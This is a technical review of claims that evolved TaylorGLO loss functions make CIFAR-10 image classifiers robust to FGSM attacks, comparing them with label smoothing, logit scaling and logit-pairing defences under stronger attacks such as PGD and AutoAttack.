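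Gonzalez then attacked the trained networks at budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. Both evolved losses beat cross-entropy at every budget, and the loss evolved against FGSM did best. The losses evolved on unaltered images were not selected for robustness, which Gonzalez and Miikkulainen write "emerged as a side benefit". On AllCNN-C, evolving the loss against FGSM did not seem to reduce accuracy on unaltered images, which was about the same as with the ordinary TaylorGLO loss.

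Both works present these results as bar charts, without a table of accuracies. They call the advantage over cross-entropy significant but give no p-values, and they don't say how many networks each bar represents. For accuracy on unaltered images, by contrast, the thesis averages ten networks per loss and reports a significance test for each comparison. Both works also omit the FGSM budget used to score losses during the search. If it was 0.1, for example, the result at 0.1 comes from the same attack, at the same strength, that was used to select the loss, so it is little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

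The bars show raw accuracy, so part of any lead under attack may come from higher accuracy without one. Without an attack, TaylorGLO is 3.06 percentage points ahead of cross-entropy on AllCNN-C and 4.18 points ahead when both use Cutout. A network that classifies more images correctly has more correct answers left after a mild attack, even if it is no harder to fool. A fairer measure would be the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassifies after the attack. The difference in starting accuracy matters much less on the Wide ResNets, where TaylorGLO starts 0.30 points ahead on 16-8 and 0.08 points behind on 28-5.

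### More robust but no more accurate

Wide ResNet 28-5 is the most interesting of the four networks because it did better under FGSM with TaylorGLO than with cross-entropy, even though it was no more accurate on unaltered test images. A further search, with the filter that rejects supposedly untrainable losses, did slightly worse still on those images, at 95.40%. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen conclude that robustness against overfitting also makes networks robust against attacks, but the test accuracy shows no sign that TaylorGLO reduced overfitting here.

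A weaker form of the overfitting account is still consistent with this. A network can be overconfident without being less accurate, and a loss that lowers its confidence might make it smoother without changing its accuracy on unaltered test images. The robustness would then come from the smoothness.

The attack experiments don't measure smoothness, and lower confidence alone isn't enough to make a network harder to fool. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally, the correct logit leads the others by about 9.1. At Baikal's minimum, the lead is only 1.43. For the second network to be harder to fool, its lead has to shrink less than a sixth as fast as the first network's when the attacker changes the pixels. It might shrink that slowly, but someone would have to measure the rate.

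One measurement in the thesis is mild evidence against the idea that TaylorGLO works by making the network smoother. Gonzalez found that AllCNN-C networks trained with TaylorGLO had a larger overall weight norm than those trained with cross-entropy, although both used weight decay, which penalises large weights. AllCNN-C has no normalisation layers to cancel out the size of the weights, so larger weights can make the output change faster with the input. They don't necessarily do so, because the norm doesn't reflect how the layers combine.

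Gonzalez and Miikkulainen offer another explanation, that TaylorGLO leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The robustness on Wide ResNet 28-5 could also be an artefact of the attack, which would explain why it came without any gain in accuracy.

### How large were the attacks?

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the pixel values, and neither description of the attack gives that scale.

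If the budgets use the usual scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest one plotted, 0.05, is large. It equals 12.75/255, about 1.6 times the standard 8/255, and 0.3 is more than nine times the standard. According to Carlini and colleagues, most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at 0.2, so the plots would extend well past any change that a person might overlook.

This would also affect what the baseline means. Strong attacks leave ordinary networks with almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, and a larger budget can't raise it. The true robust accuracy of the cross-entropy networks at 0.05 and above would therefore be close to zero, and any accuracy they kept under FGSM would show how often a single step missed an adversarial example that existed. FGSM results alone can't show whether the networks trained with evolved losses kept more accuracy because they were more robust or because the single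 step missed more often.

The other common arrangement is to standardise the pixels before the attack, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. In that case, a budget of 0.05 would be only about 3/255 and 0.3 would be about 19/255. The standard 8/255 would fall between the plotted budgets of 0.1 and 0.15, so the experiment would cover a much more useful range.

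The formula in the thesis also has no clipping step. At the largest budget, a pixel of 0.9 on the 0 to 1 scale could become 1.2, which an ordinary image file can't store. This gives the attacker slightly more freedom than usual, but it does so for all three losses, so it probably doesn't explain their ranking.

### Which loss did the attack maximise?

FGSM moves every pixel in the direction that increases a loss the attacker chooses. Cross-entropy is the obvious choice if the network was trained with it, but if the network was trained with a TaylorGLO loss, the attacker could use either that loss or cross-entropy.

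Gonzalez writes the attack with a general symbol, L(x, y, θ), and doesn't say which loss it stands for. The wording slightly suggests the training loss, because Gonzalez and Miikkulainen use the same symbol in their formula for a training step, and both works take the gradients from "a backward pass" without mentioning a separate loss for the attack. This is weak evidence, since many people would describe the attack the same way after using cross-entropy throughout.

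The choice matters because evolved losses can rise again at high confidence, where an attack that maximises them goes the wrong way.

#### A calculation with Baikal

Gonzalez attacked only TaylorGLO networks in these tests, but Baikal is the easier loss to start with because its formula is not in doubt. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and each wrong class about 0.011. Multiplied by ten, the Baikal loss is

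1/p − log p − 9 log((1 − p)/9) = 41.7.

The same expression is 47.8 at p = 0.95 and 35.7 at p = 0.8, so the nearest way to increase the loss is to raise p. The loss is also high when the network is badly wrong, but p has to fall to about 0.054 before the loss returns to 41.7. Between the starting point and p = 0.054 the loss is lower, with its minimum near p = 0.32. FGSM uses only the slope at the starting point, so it steps toward higher p.

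Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the slopes of the loss with respect to the ten logits must add up to zero. When the nine wrong classes have equal probabilities, their slopes must also be equal, because Baikal and cross-entropy treat those classes alike. An attack can therefore only lower the correct logit and raise the others, or do the opposite. Wherever one of these attacks makes a pixel brighter, the other makes it darker by the same amount.

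Cross-entropy always gives the step that lowers p. At p = 0.9, Baikal gives the opposite step.

Suppose, for example, that the network responds linearly and the budget is enough to shift the correct logit's lead by 5. At p = 0.9 the lead is 4.39. FGSM on cross-entropy reduces it to −0.61, and the network misclassifies the image, with p at about 0.06. If FGSM uses Baikal instead, the lead increases to 9.39 and the classification stays correct, with p above 0.999. An experimenter using Baikal would count this image as robust, although the same step with its sign reversed would have caused an error.

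The table gives the slope of three losses with respect to the correct class's logit, again for ten classes with equal wrong-class probabilities. FGSM lowers the correct logit, as an attacker wants, when the slope is negative, and raises it when the slope is positive. The slope's size doesn't matter for FGSM, which keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel.

| Loss that FGSM maximises | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
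|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Baikal | −3.00 | −0.33 | +3.00 | +7.89 | +8.89 |
| TaylorGLO loss for AllCNN-C | +2.18 | +6.05 | +14.96 | +11.21 | +1.38 |

#### The same calculation for AllCNN-C

The last row uses the coefficients that Gonzalez and Miikkulainen published for the loss evolved on AllCNN-C. At p = 0.9, the coefficient γ is about −499.9 for the correct class and −375.4 for each wrong class. Training therefore lowers the correct logit, and an attack that maximises the same loss raises it.

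Integrating the published coefficients gives the loss itself. Multiplied by ten, and leaving out a constant, it is approximately

65.1 Σₖ pₖ² + 3.74 Σₖ pₖ³ − 1.45p + 0.60p².

Only the last two terms depend on the label, and they are small. The two sums penalise the network for concentrating its probability on a few classes, whichever classes those are. By this formula, the loss is 68.0 when the network is certain of the correct class, 68.9 when it is certain of a wrong class, 32.9 when it splits its probability evenly between the correct class and one wrong class, and 6.4 when it spreads its probability evenly over all ten classes.

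To turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one, an attacker would have to lower the loss from about 68 to about 33 before raising it again. An FGSM step moves in the direction that increases the loss, so it pushes the network further towards whichever class is already ahead. If two classes share all the probability, the step raises the correct class's probability p whenever p is above 0.503, which is true of nearly every such image the network classifies correctly.

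These coefficients may be wrong, since the minimum they imply, at p = 0.11, doesn't fit the confidence levels that Gonzalez recorded. Comparing the table with the published attraction curve for the same loss doesn't show whether the coefficients are right, because both use them. The curve and the table agree at p = 0.9, where the curve's formula gives −0.90, the strongest possible push away from the correct label at that point. They disagree at p = 0.3 because of the sign error in the curve's formula, which gives a strong pull towards the label (+0.70), while the learning rule gives a push away.

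The training record suggests that many images could be affected. By the published formula, most of the sampled training images had target probabilities above 0.52 in later epochs, and in that range the loss rises with the target probability under either version of the formula. If Gonzalez attacked AllCNN-C by maximising this loss, the attack would, to first order, have raised the probability of the correct class for images like these. Test images usually get somewhat lower confidence than training images, so the proportion affected could be smaller in the actual experiment.

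#### If the attack used the evolved loss

In that case, the bars for different losses would not show the same attack. The attack would have pointed the right way for the cross-entropy networks but often the wrong way for the TaylorGLO networks. TaylorGLO could then beat cross-entropy at every budget without being any harder to fool, and could do so on Wide ResNet 28-5 without any improvement in accuracy.

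The search for FGSM-resistant losses would have a worse problem, because each candidate's eight parameters would control both the network's training and the direction of the attack. CMA-ES could raise the score by finding a loss that trains well and misdirects its own attack, and the score would not favor real robustness, which is harder to achieve. This would make the best results in the charts the least trustworthy.

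A drop in accuracy at larger budgets wouldn't rule this out. The loss gradient at the original image is reliable only for small changes. A step of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale is so large that it could damage the image in any direction, so accuracy might well fall even if a small step in the same direction would help the classifier.

#### If the attack used cross-entropy

In that case the objection fails completely, because the attack always starts in a harmful direction, however the network was trained. The comparison might even be slightly biased against TaylorGLO, since vanishing gradients are more likely to protect an overconfident baseline than a network trained to be less confident.

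The experiment would still use only one weak attack, but TaylorGLO's advantage over cross-entropy would be real for that attack and would need an explanation.

#### How to settle it

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen link to public code for TaylorGLO. If it includes the attack script, the line that computes the gradient would show which loss the attack used. A rerun would take little compute, since AllCNN-C has only 1.37 million parameters and the published coefficients are enough to train it. Anyone could train one set of networks with the TaylorGLO loss and another with cross-entropy, then attack both with FGSM on cross-entropy. If the networks trained with the TaylorGLO loss don't get near the reported 92.71% on unaltered images, the published coefficients are probably wrong.

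### The attacks still to run

Even a correctly aimed FGSM attack takes only one step, so PGD is the obvious next test. Its extra steps help only if the attack maximises something that leads to errors. With an evolved loss, PGD could take a hundred small steps up the wrong side of the minimum and leave the network more confident in the correct answer.

AutoAttack would cover most of this, because the losses it maximises don't depend on the loss that trained the network. Its Square Attack would be especially informative because it doesn't use gradients. If it left a TaylorGLO network with less accuracy than FGSM did at the same budget, that would be good evidence that the FGSM gradients were misleading.

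Gonzalez and Miikkulainen leave black-box attacks and adversarial training to future work, though they think custom losses might make adversarial training more effective. They also did not design an adaptive attack for these losses. A first version would be simple because the minimum of the loss is known in principle. An attacker can ignore the loss and directly reduce the correct logit's lead over the largest incorrect logit.

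A stronger attack during the search would also have been feasible. FGSM needs one gradient per validation image, while a 20-step PGD attack needs 20. For 5,000 validation images, that is 100,000 gradients, about as many as two passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This would add noticeably but not prohibitively to the computation for each partial training. If the attack used a fixed loss such as cross-entropy rather than the candidate itself, a loss would be less likely to score well just because single-step attacks are weak.

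The robustness tests also cover only CIFAR-10, although Gonzalez evolved losses for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-100 too. PyramidNet on CIFAR-100 would be a particularly good test, because TaylorGLO made it less accurate on unaltered images. If it still became more robust, reduced overfitting would look even less likely as the cause, whereas a drop in robustness would somewhat support that explanation.

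The charts compare TaylorGLO only with cross-entropy. A network trained with cross-entropy plus some other method of reducing overconfidence might do as well under FGSM. If so, little of TaylorGLO's robustness would be due to the evolved formula itself. The Cutout comparison doesn't rule this out, because both the baseline and the TaylorGLO networks used Cutout.

### The 2025 version and later work

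The paper was revised with Xin Qiu for the 2025 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation. The new abstract makes a slightly more modest claim. The 2021 abstract describes the networks as "robust against adversarial attacks", while the new one describes them as "more robust" and says the paper demonstrates this with adversarial inputs.

No other group appears to have published a replication of the FGSM tests. Later work on evolved losses has mostly focused on accuracy and speed. *Adaptive Meta-Loss Networks* (2026), for example, uses evolution to adjust the loss. It reports better accuracy, convergence and adaptability than cross-entropy and mean squared error on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but its abstract doesn't mention adversarial attacks.

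Specialists in evolutionary attacks and defences now ask for more detail than Gonzalez and Miikkulainen gave. In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) say a complete evaluation should state the threat model (what the attacker knows and may change), the total search budget and the number of independent runs. For the robustness of image classifiers, they refer readers to RobustBench, the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Nobody seems to have published an AutoAttack result for a TaylorGLO network.

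## Label smoothing under weak and strong attacks

Label smoothing is the hand-designed method most similar to the evolved losses, and researchers have tested it against much stronger attacks. It sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Networks trained this way often do very well under FGSM but lose nearly all of that accuracy under stronger attacks.

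### Smoothed labels and the size of the logits

With n classes and a smoothing factor α, the target is 1 − α(n − 1)/n for the correct class and α/n for each wrong class. For ten classes and α = 0.1, that gives 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is still cross-entropy, but every class now contributes:

−0.91 log p − 0.01 Σ log pⱼ, summed over the wrong classes j.

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, so at α = 0.1 the correct logit should exceed the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. At α = 0.9 the targets are 0.19 and 0.09, and the difference falls to 0.75. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured logits close to these values in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. The logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9.

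The smoothed loss rises again past its minimum, as Baikal does. For ten classes, the two losses have their minimum at the same target probability, 0.32, when α ≈ 0.76, which is very heavy smoothing.

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) prove in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* that label smoothing is equivalent to adding a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy. The penalty is proportional to the correct logit's lead over the average wrong logit. As the lead grows, each further increase reduces cross-entropy by less but adds the same amount to the penalty, so the logits eventually stop growing.

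### The label-smoothing theorem

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that for any TaylorGLO loss and any degree of label smoothing α between 0 and 1, there is a TaylorGLO loss with different parameters that trains a network on ordinary labels exactly as the original would on smoothed ones.

The proof uses γₖ, the loss's push on output k. For a third-order polynomial,

γₖ = c₁ + c_h pₖ + c_hh pₖ² + c_hy pₖyₖ + c_y yₖ + c_yy yₖ².

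Take a wrong class, whose ordinary label yₖ is 0. The term c_hy pₖyₖ is then zero. Smoothing raises the label to α/n, so the term becomes c_hy(α/n)pₖ, which has the same form as c_h pₖ. A loss with ordinary labels can reproduce it by using

ĉ_h = c_h + c_hy · α/n.

Matching the correct class in the same way gives ĉ_hy = (1 − α)c_hy, and the other coefficients follow similarly. In the published AllCNN-C loss, c_h is −130.264 and c_hy is −1.206. Smoothing with α = 0.1 would change them to −130.276 and −1.085.

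This proves that evolved losses can encode label smoothing, but it doesn't show that they do. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen say only that TaylorGLO "may discover and utilize" it. Inspecting the coefficients wouldn't show whether an evolved loss uses smoothing, because the substitution can be reversed, which makes every TaylorGLO loss the smoothed version of some other TaylorGLO loss for any α below 1.

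The theorem also concerns smoothed polynomials, while the robustness studies applied smoothing to cross-entropy, which a third-order polynomial approximates poorly. Those studies can still test the broader idea that discouraging overconfidence makes a network harder to fool.

### From one step to a thousand

Label smoothing has been used as a defence since at least Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2016 chapter that Goodfellow (2016) included in a lecture. Later studies tested it on CIFAR-10 against much stronger attacks. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, used an 18-layer ResNet and a budget of 0.03. Fu and colleagues used the much larger Wide ResNet 34-10, a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.9. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with adversarially trained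 networks for comparison.

| Study | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Label smoothing | 86.9 | 54.7 | 34.4 | 7.2 |
| Summers and Dinneen | Adversarial | 75.8 | 50.5 | 45.3 | 45.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | Label smoothing | 94.74 | 67.17 | 74.83 | 0.15 |
| Fu and colleagues | Adversarial | 86.83 | 56.88 | 51.24 | 49.13 |

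Summers and Dinneen use PGD with 1,000 steps as their stronger attack, while Fu and colleagues use output diversified initialisation (ODI), which starts PGD from 20 points chosen to produce varied logits.

Under FGSM, both smoothed networks are more accurate than the adversarially trained ones. Under the stronger attacks, their accuracy falls to almost zero, while the adversarially trained networks stay close to their 20-step results. Summers and Dinneen also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, which reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

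Some warning signs were visible without the stronger attacks. On the Wide ResNet, FGSM reduced accuracy more than 20-step PGD did, which Athalye and colleagues list as a symptom of gradient masking. On the smaller ResNet, a smoothing strength of 0.01 raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as smoothing increased. Mixup, which trains on averaged pairs of images and so also softens the labels, raised accuracy under FGSM to 30.8% but left accuracy under 10-step PGD at zero.

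The defence also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network kept 11.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. On SVHN, with a budget of 12/255, the figures were 50.8% and 1.3%.

Goibert and Dohmatob judged label smoothing more favourably, but they used weaker attacks. A CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with smoothing of α = 0.4 kept 38.9% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.05. It kept 15.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error, but they concede in a footnote that more iterations "would have broken the models".

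Their MNIST results also look like masking. With α = 0.005, a small network kept 81.7% accuracy under repeated FGSM steps at a budget of 0.2 and 81.5% at 0.4. Doubling such a large budget should have lowered accuracy far more.

They also argue that smoothing helps by reducing how fast the logits change with the pixels. But smoothing also shrinks the correct logit's lead over the other logits, and their printed condition for a successful attack has a 1 where that lead should be.

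*Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) has a similar limitation. It proposes building each class's soft label from the network's own predictions, and reports the lowest error of the methods compared under FGSM and 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. It describes 20 steps as enough, but in Summers and Dinneen's test, going from 20 to 1,000 steps removed four fifths of the label-smoothed network's remaining accuracy.

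Label smoothing resisted transfer attacks in one study but not in another. When Summers and Dinneen made adversarial examples on an ordinary network with 10-step PGD, a second ordinary network classified 26.8% of them correctly and a smoothed one 66.7%. The smoothed network classified 67.3% correctly when the examples came from another smoothed network, and 60.8% when that attack used 1,000 steps. In Fu and colleagues' test, however, a smoothed network classified only 8.15% of PGD examples from an ordinary network correctly, while an adversarially trained one classified 85.15%. The studies used different architectures and possibly different smoothing strengths, but neither isolates the cause of the discrepancy.

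More recent results for standard training are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10%. In two of the training set-ups it compares, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

Android malware detection, where inputs are program features rather than pixels, provides a partial exception. *DeepTrust* (2025) mixes the true labels with the predictions of a random forest, a different kind of classifier. Giving those predictions a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved robustness, while large weights reduced it. In Fu and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, resistance to PGD became substantial only above α = 0.3 and peaked at 0.9. Baikal's equivalent of 0.76 is well inside that range.

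A loss that only discourages overconfidence can produce a large gain under FGSM even when a stronger attack defeats the network almost completely. This weakens the case for TaylorGLO, even if its attacks followed the gradient in the right direction. Fu and colleagues' FGSM and PGD attacks maximised ordinary cross-entropy, so the reversed gradient that may have affected the TaylorGLO tests doesn't explain their results.

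### How the logit scale misdirects an attack

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes a network's answers, but it can change where a gradient attack goes. For a correctly classified image, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels as

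Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_correct), summed over the wrong classes j.

Each wrong class therefore affects the step in proportion to its probability. An attacker needs only one wrong class, usually the nearest, to overtake the correct one, but when the output is nearly uniform, all the wrong classes affect the step by similar amounts.

Suppose a ten-class network trained with heavy label smoothing is given an image of a cat. The cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 0.6 and each of the other eight by 0.77. Dog then has a probability of about 0.104 and the other eight classes about 0.088 each, so dog accounts for only 13% of the total probability on wrong classes.

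Suppose the attacker can make a change that cuts the lead over dog by 0.7 and raises the lead over each of the other eight by 0.2. This would make the network answer "dog". But the gradient gives the lead over dog a weight of 0.13 and the other eight leads a combined weight of 0.87, so the change has 0.13 × 0.7 = 0.09 in its favour and 0.87 × 0.2 = 0.17 against it. FGSM therefore makes the opposite change, which raises the lead over dog to 1.3 and cuts the other leads to 0.57, and the network still answers "cat".

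Multiplying the logits by ten raises dog's share of the weight to 41%. The comparison becomes 0.28 in favour and 0.12 against, and FGSM takes the right step. Larger multipliers aim even better until computer arithmetic gets in the way:

| Logits multiplied by | Lead over dog | Dog's share of the weight | FGSM step on cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 13% | Wrong direction |
| 10 | 6 | 41% | Right direction |
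| 20 | 12 | 79% | Right direction |
| 200 | 120 | All weights round to zero | None |

At a lead of 120, dog's probability is about 10⁻⁵², and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The gradient loses the part that lowers the cat logit even earlier, at a lead of about 17, because p rounds to exactly 1.

A margin loss is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit. It avoids both problems because it contains no probabilities that could spread the step or round to zero. In the example, it gives the right step in all four rows.

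Rescaling the logits also works with a suitable multiplier. MIFPE, an earlier loss by Yu and others, divides the logits by the lead over the nearest class, so that this lead becomes 1. Yu and colleagues now choose the scale by minimising the rounding error, and report stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy, a margin loss, the DLR loss or MIFPE.

Reducing rounding error doesn't necessarily correct the attack's direction, though. In the cat example, setting the lead to 1 raises dog's share only from 13% to 14%, and FGSM still moves in the wrong direction. A smoothed network may need its logits enlarged much more than that.

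Better aim wasn't enough to break Fu and colleagues' smoothed network either. Twenty-step PGD on a margin loss left 74.10% accuracy, hardly less than the 74.83% it left on cross-entropy. APGD on cross-entropy, the first attack in AutoAttack, cut accuracy to 6.86%. (They label this result AutoAttack, but they ran only that one component.)

The gradient's spread over wrong classes can't be the main obstacle in that network. Fu and colleagues think attacks get stuck in poor solutions near the original image, and that larger steps or a different starting point get them out. Their Carlini–Wagner tests, which limited the overall size of the change instead of the change per pixel, support this. The attack left 37.83% accuracy when it started at the photograph and 8.49% when it started from a black image. But they changed several settings at once in some of the other comparisons, and they say they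 have not found the underlying reason.

### Raising confidence also defeats weak attacks

If low confidence itself made networks robust, high confidence should make them easier to attack. Several experiments found the reverse under gradient attacks.

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not during testing or attacks. A network trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits 100 times larger to reach the same training loss as one trained at a temperature of 1, so removing the division can leave it extremely confident.

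They attacked CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. For a ResNet-50, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% at a temperature of 1, 0.56% at 10, 91.09% at 30 and 94.29% at 100, almost the same as the 95.05% on unaltered images. For a vision transformer, increasing the temperature from 1 to 10 raised accuracy from 0% to 89.07% under PGD, but only from 31.69% to 31.89% under a Carlini–Wagner attack.

Xuan and colleagues interpret the PGD results as added robustness, and argue that attacking at the normal temperature keeps the gradients from weakening. A more likely explanation is that rounding made the gradients vanish. They don't report the logit sizes, but the results jump suddenly under PGD and barely change under the other attack, as they would if the gradients had vanished. Their Carlini–Wagner figures don't establish robustness either, since that attack left 31.69% accuracy on a transformer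 that PGD had already reduced to zero.

*Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) found that positive label smoothing lowered FGSM's success rate at 8/255 on almost all the networks tested. Negative smoothing, which sets the correct target above 1 and so keeps rewarding larger logits, could lower it further. Because the two methods change confidence in opposite directions, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low confidence protects the network.

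Defensive distillation, which trains one network on another's softened outputs, is an older precedent. It looked effective until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presented attacks that succeeded against it.

Logit scale can also mislead attacks that don't use gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying the logits by a different random number on each query. This keeps the predicted class the same but makes the scores that Square Attack compares unreliable. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who has the weights can leave out the multiplier.

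### Smoothing combined with adversarial training

Label smoothing has worked better when added to adversarial training. Summers and Dinneen combined adversarial training with mild label smoothing, mixup, a penalty on large logits and a term that pushes the logits of clean and attacked images to match. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 1,000-step PGD rose from 45.2% to 51.1%.

The gain was smaller under the gradient-free SPSA attack, from 45.4% to 47.9%, which Summers and Dinneen take as a sign of some gradient masking. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.8% to 68.5%. The 2.5-point gain under SPSA came from the whole combination, so how much label smoothing contributed is unknown.

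*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested several ways of limiting the logits during adversarial training against gradient attacks and two gradient-free attacks, and found that these limits can improve robustness. Smoothed labels can also come from a second network or from an average of the network's earlier predictions. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), these labels improve adversarial training and reduce robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images declines as training continues, but researchers still lack a unified explanation.

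The benefit of label smoothing depends on which labels are smoothed. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and had a classifier guess their labels. Smoothing only those labels reduced robust accuracy, even though it should have limited the harm from wrong guesses. The amount of smoothing had no clear relationship to the result.

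## Redesigned losses that failed when the attacker changed the attack

Two other defences used a new loss instead of softened labels. Adversarial logit pairing had a reported robust accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet, and the Max-Mahalanobis center loss had a reported 24.8% on CIFAR-10. Later evaluators reduced both to below 1%. They mostly ran the same kind of attack for longer against logit pairing, and they changed the attack's objective for the center loss.

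### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, wanted a defence that worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They started with adversarial training on a mixture of unaltered and attacked images. They then added a penalty for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its attacked version. For a batch of m images, the loss is

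J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²,

where J is the adversarial training loss, f gives the logits, x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The targeted attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255 and took at most ten steps. Against them, an ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy, a network trained adversarially without the logit pairing penalty kept 3.9%, and one trained with adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9%.

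Kannan and colleagues also tried two losses that take less compute because they need no attacked images. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, this made networks look much more robust on MNIST and SVHN. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small and so discouraging overconfidence. So they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing, and this did even better on MNIST. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen give much the same explanation for their evolved losses, so logit squeezing is a closer precedent for TaylorGLO than adversarial logit pairing is.

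About four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) overturned the ImageNet result in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran the published code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, which already lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer for 98.6% of images. When the attacker aimed for any wrong answer rather than a specific one, accuracy was 0.1%. PGD needed more steps against this network than against an ordinary one, but at this budget accuracy fell to near zero for both.

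Kannan and colleagues said that the 27.9% came from different networks, which had not been released. Their paper describes an Inception network, while the released one was a ResNet. So the 0.6% is not strictly a re-measurement of the 27.9%, but it does show that the method can produce a network with almost no robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made the surface bumpier and lowered the loss close to the image. They also noted that, unlike ordinary adversarial training, logit pairing computes part of its loss on unaltered images and trains against attacks that aim at one wrong class instead of looking for the worst allowed change.

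### More steps and more starting points

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three losses on smaller datasets. They trained most of the networks themselves, but they also attacked a released logit-pairing network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They ran PGD in three ways:

- **Default:** 40 small steps on MNIST or 10 on the other datasets, from one starting point.
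- **Longer:** 200 or 400 larger steps, from one starting point.
- **Restarted:** the longer attack from 10,000 starting points on MNIST or 100 on the other datasets.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent, at a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other datasets. Since 16/255 is twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, even the adversarially trained networks have low scores at that budget.

| Dataset | Training | Default | Longer | Restarted |
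|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST | Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean logit pairing | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
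| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Released logit-pairing network | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

(The adversarial logit pairing rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use the version that adds the penalty to ordinary training. It still needs attacked images, because the penalty compares each image with its attacked copy.)

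Under the default attack on CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training, scoring 27.0% against 16.0%. The restarted attack reversed that order. The attacker used cross-entropy loss throughout, so the results changed only because of the different steps and starting points.

Restarts matter when the loss surface has many separate peaks. On MNIST, Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD 10,000 times on single images and plotted the final losses. For some images, only a few runs reached a loss above 2.3. Above that value, a ten-class network must be wrong, because the target probability is below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. If one run in a thousand succeeds on a given image, a single run will almost certainly miss the adversarial example, 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of finding it, and 10,000 runs have a more than 99.99% chance.

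Step size also mattered. The default on MNIST was 0.01 per step, while the stronger attack moved each pixel by about 0.2 per step, roughly two thirds of the perturbation budget. Steps that large can jump over small bumps in the loss surface.

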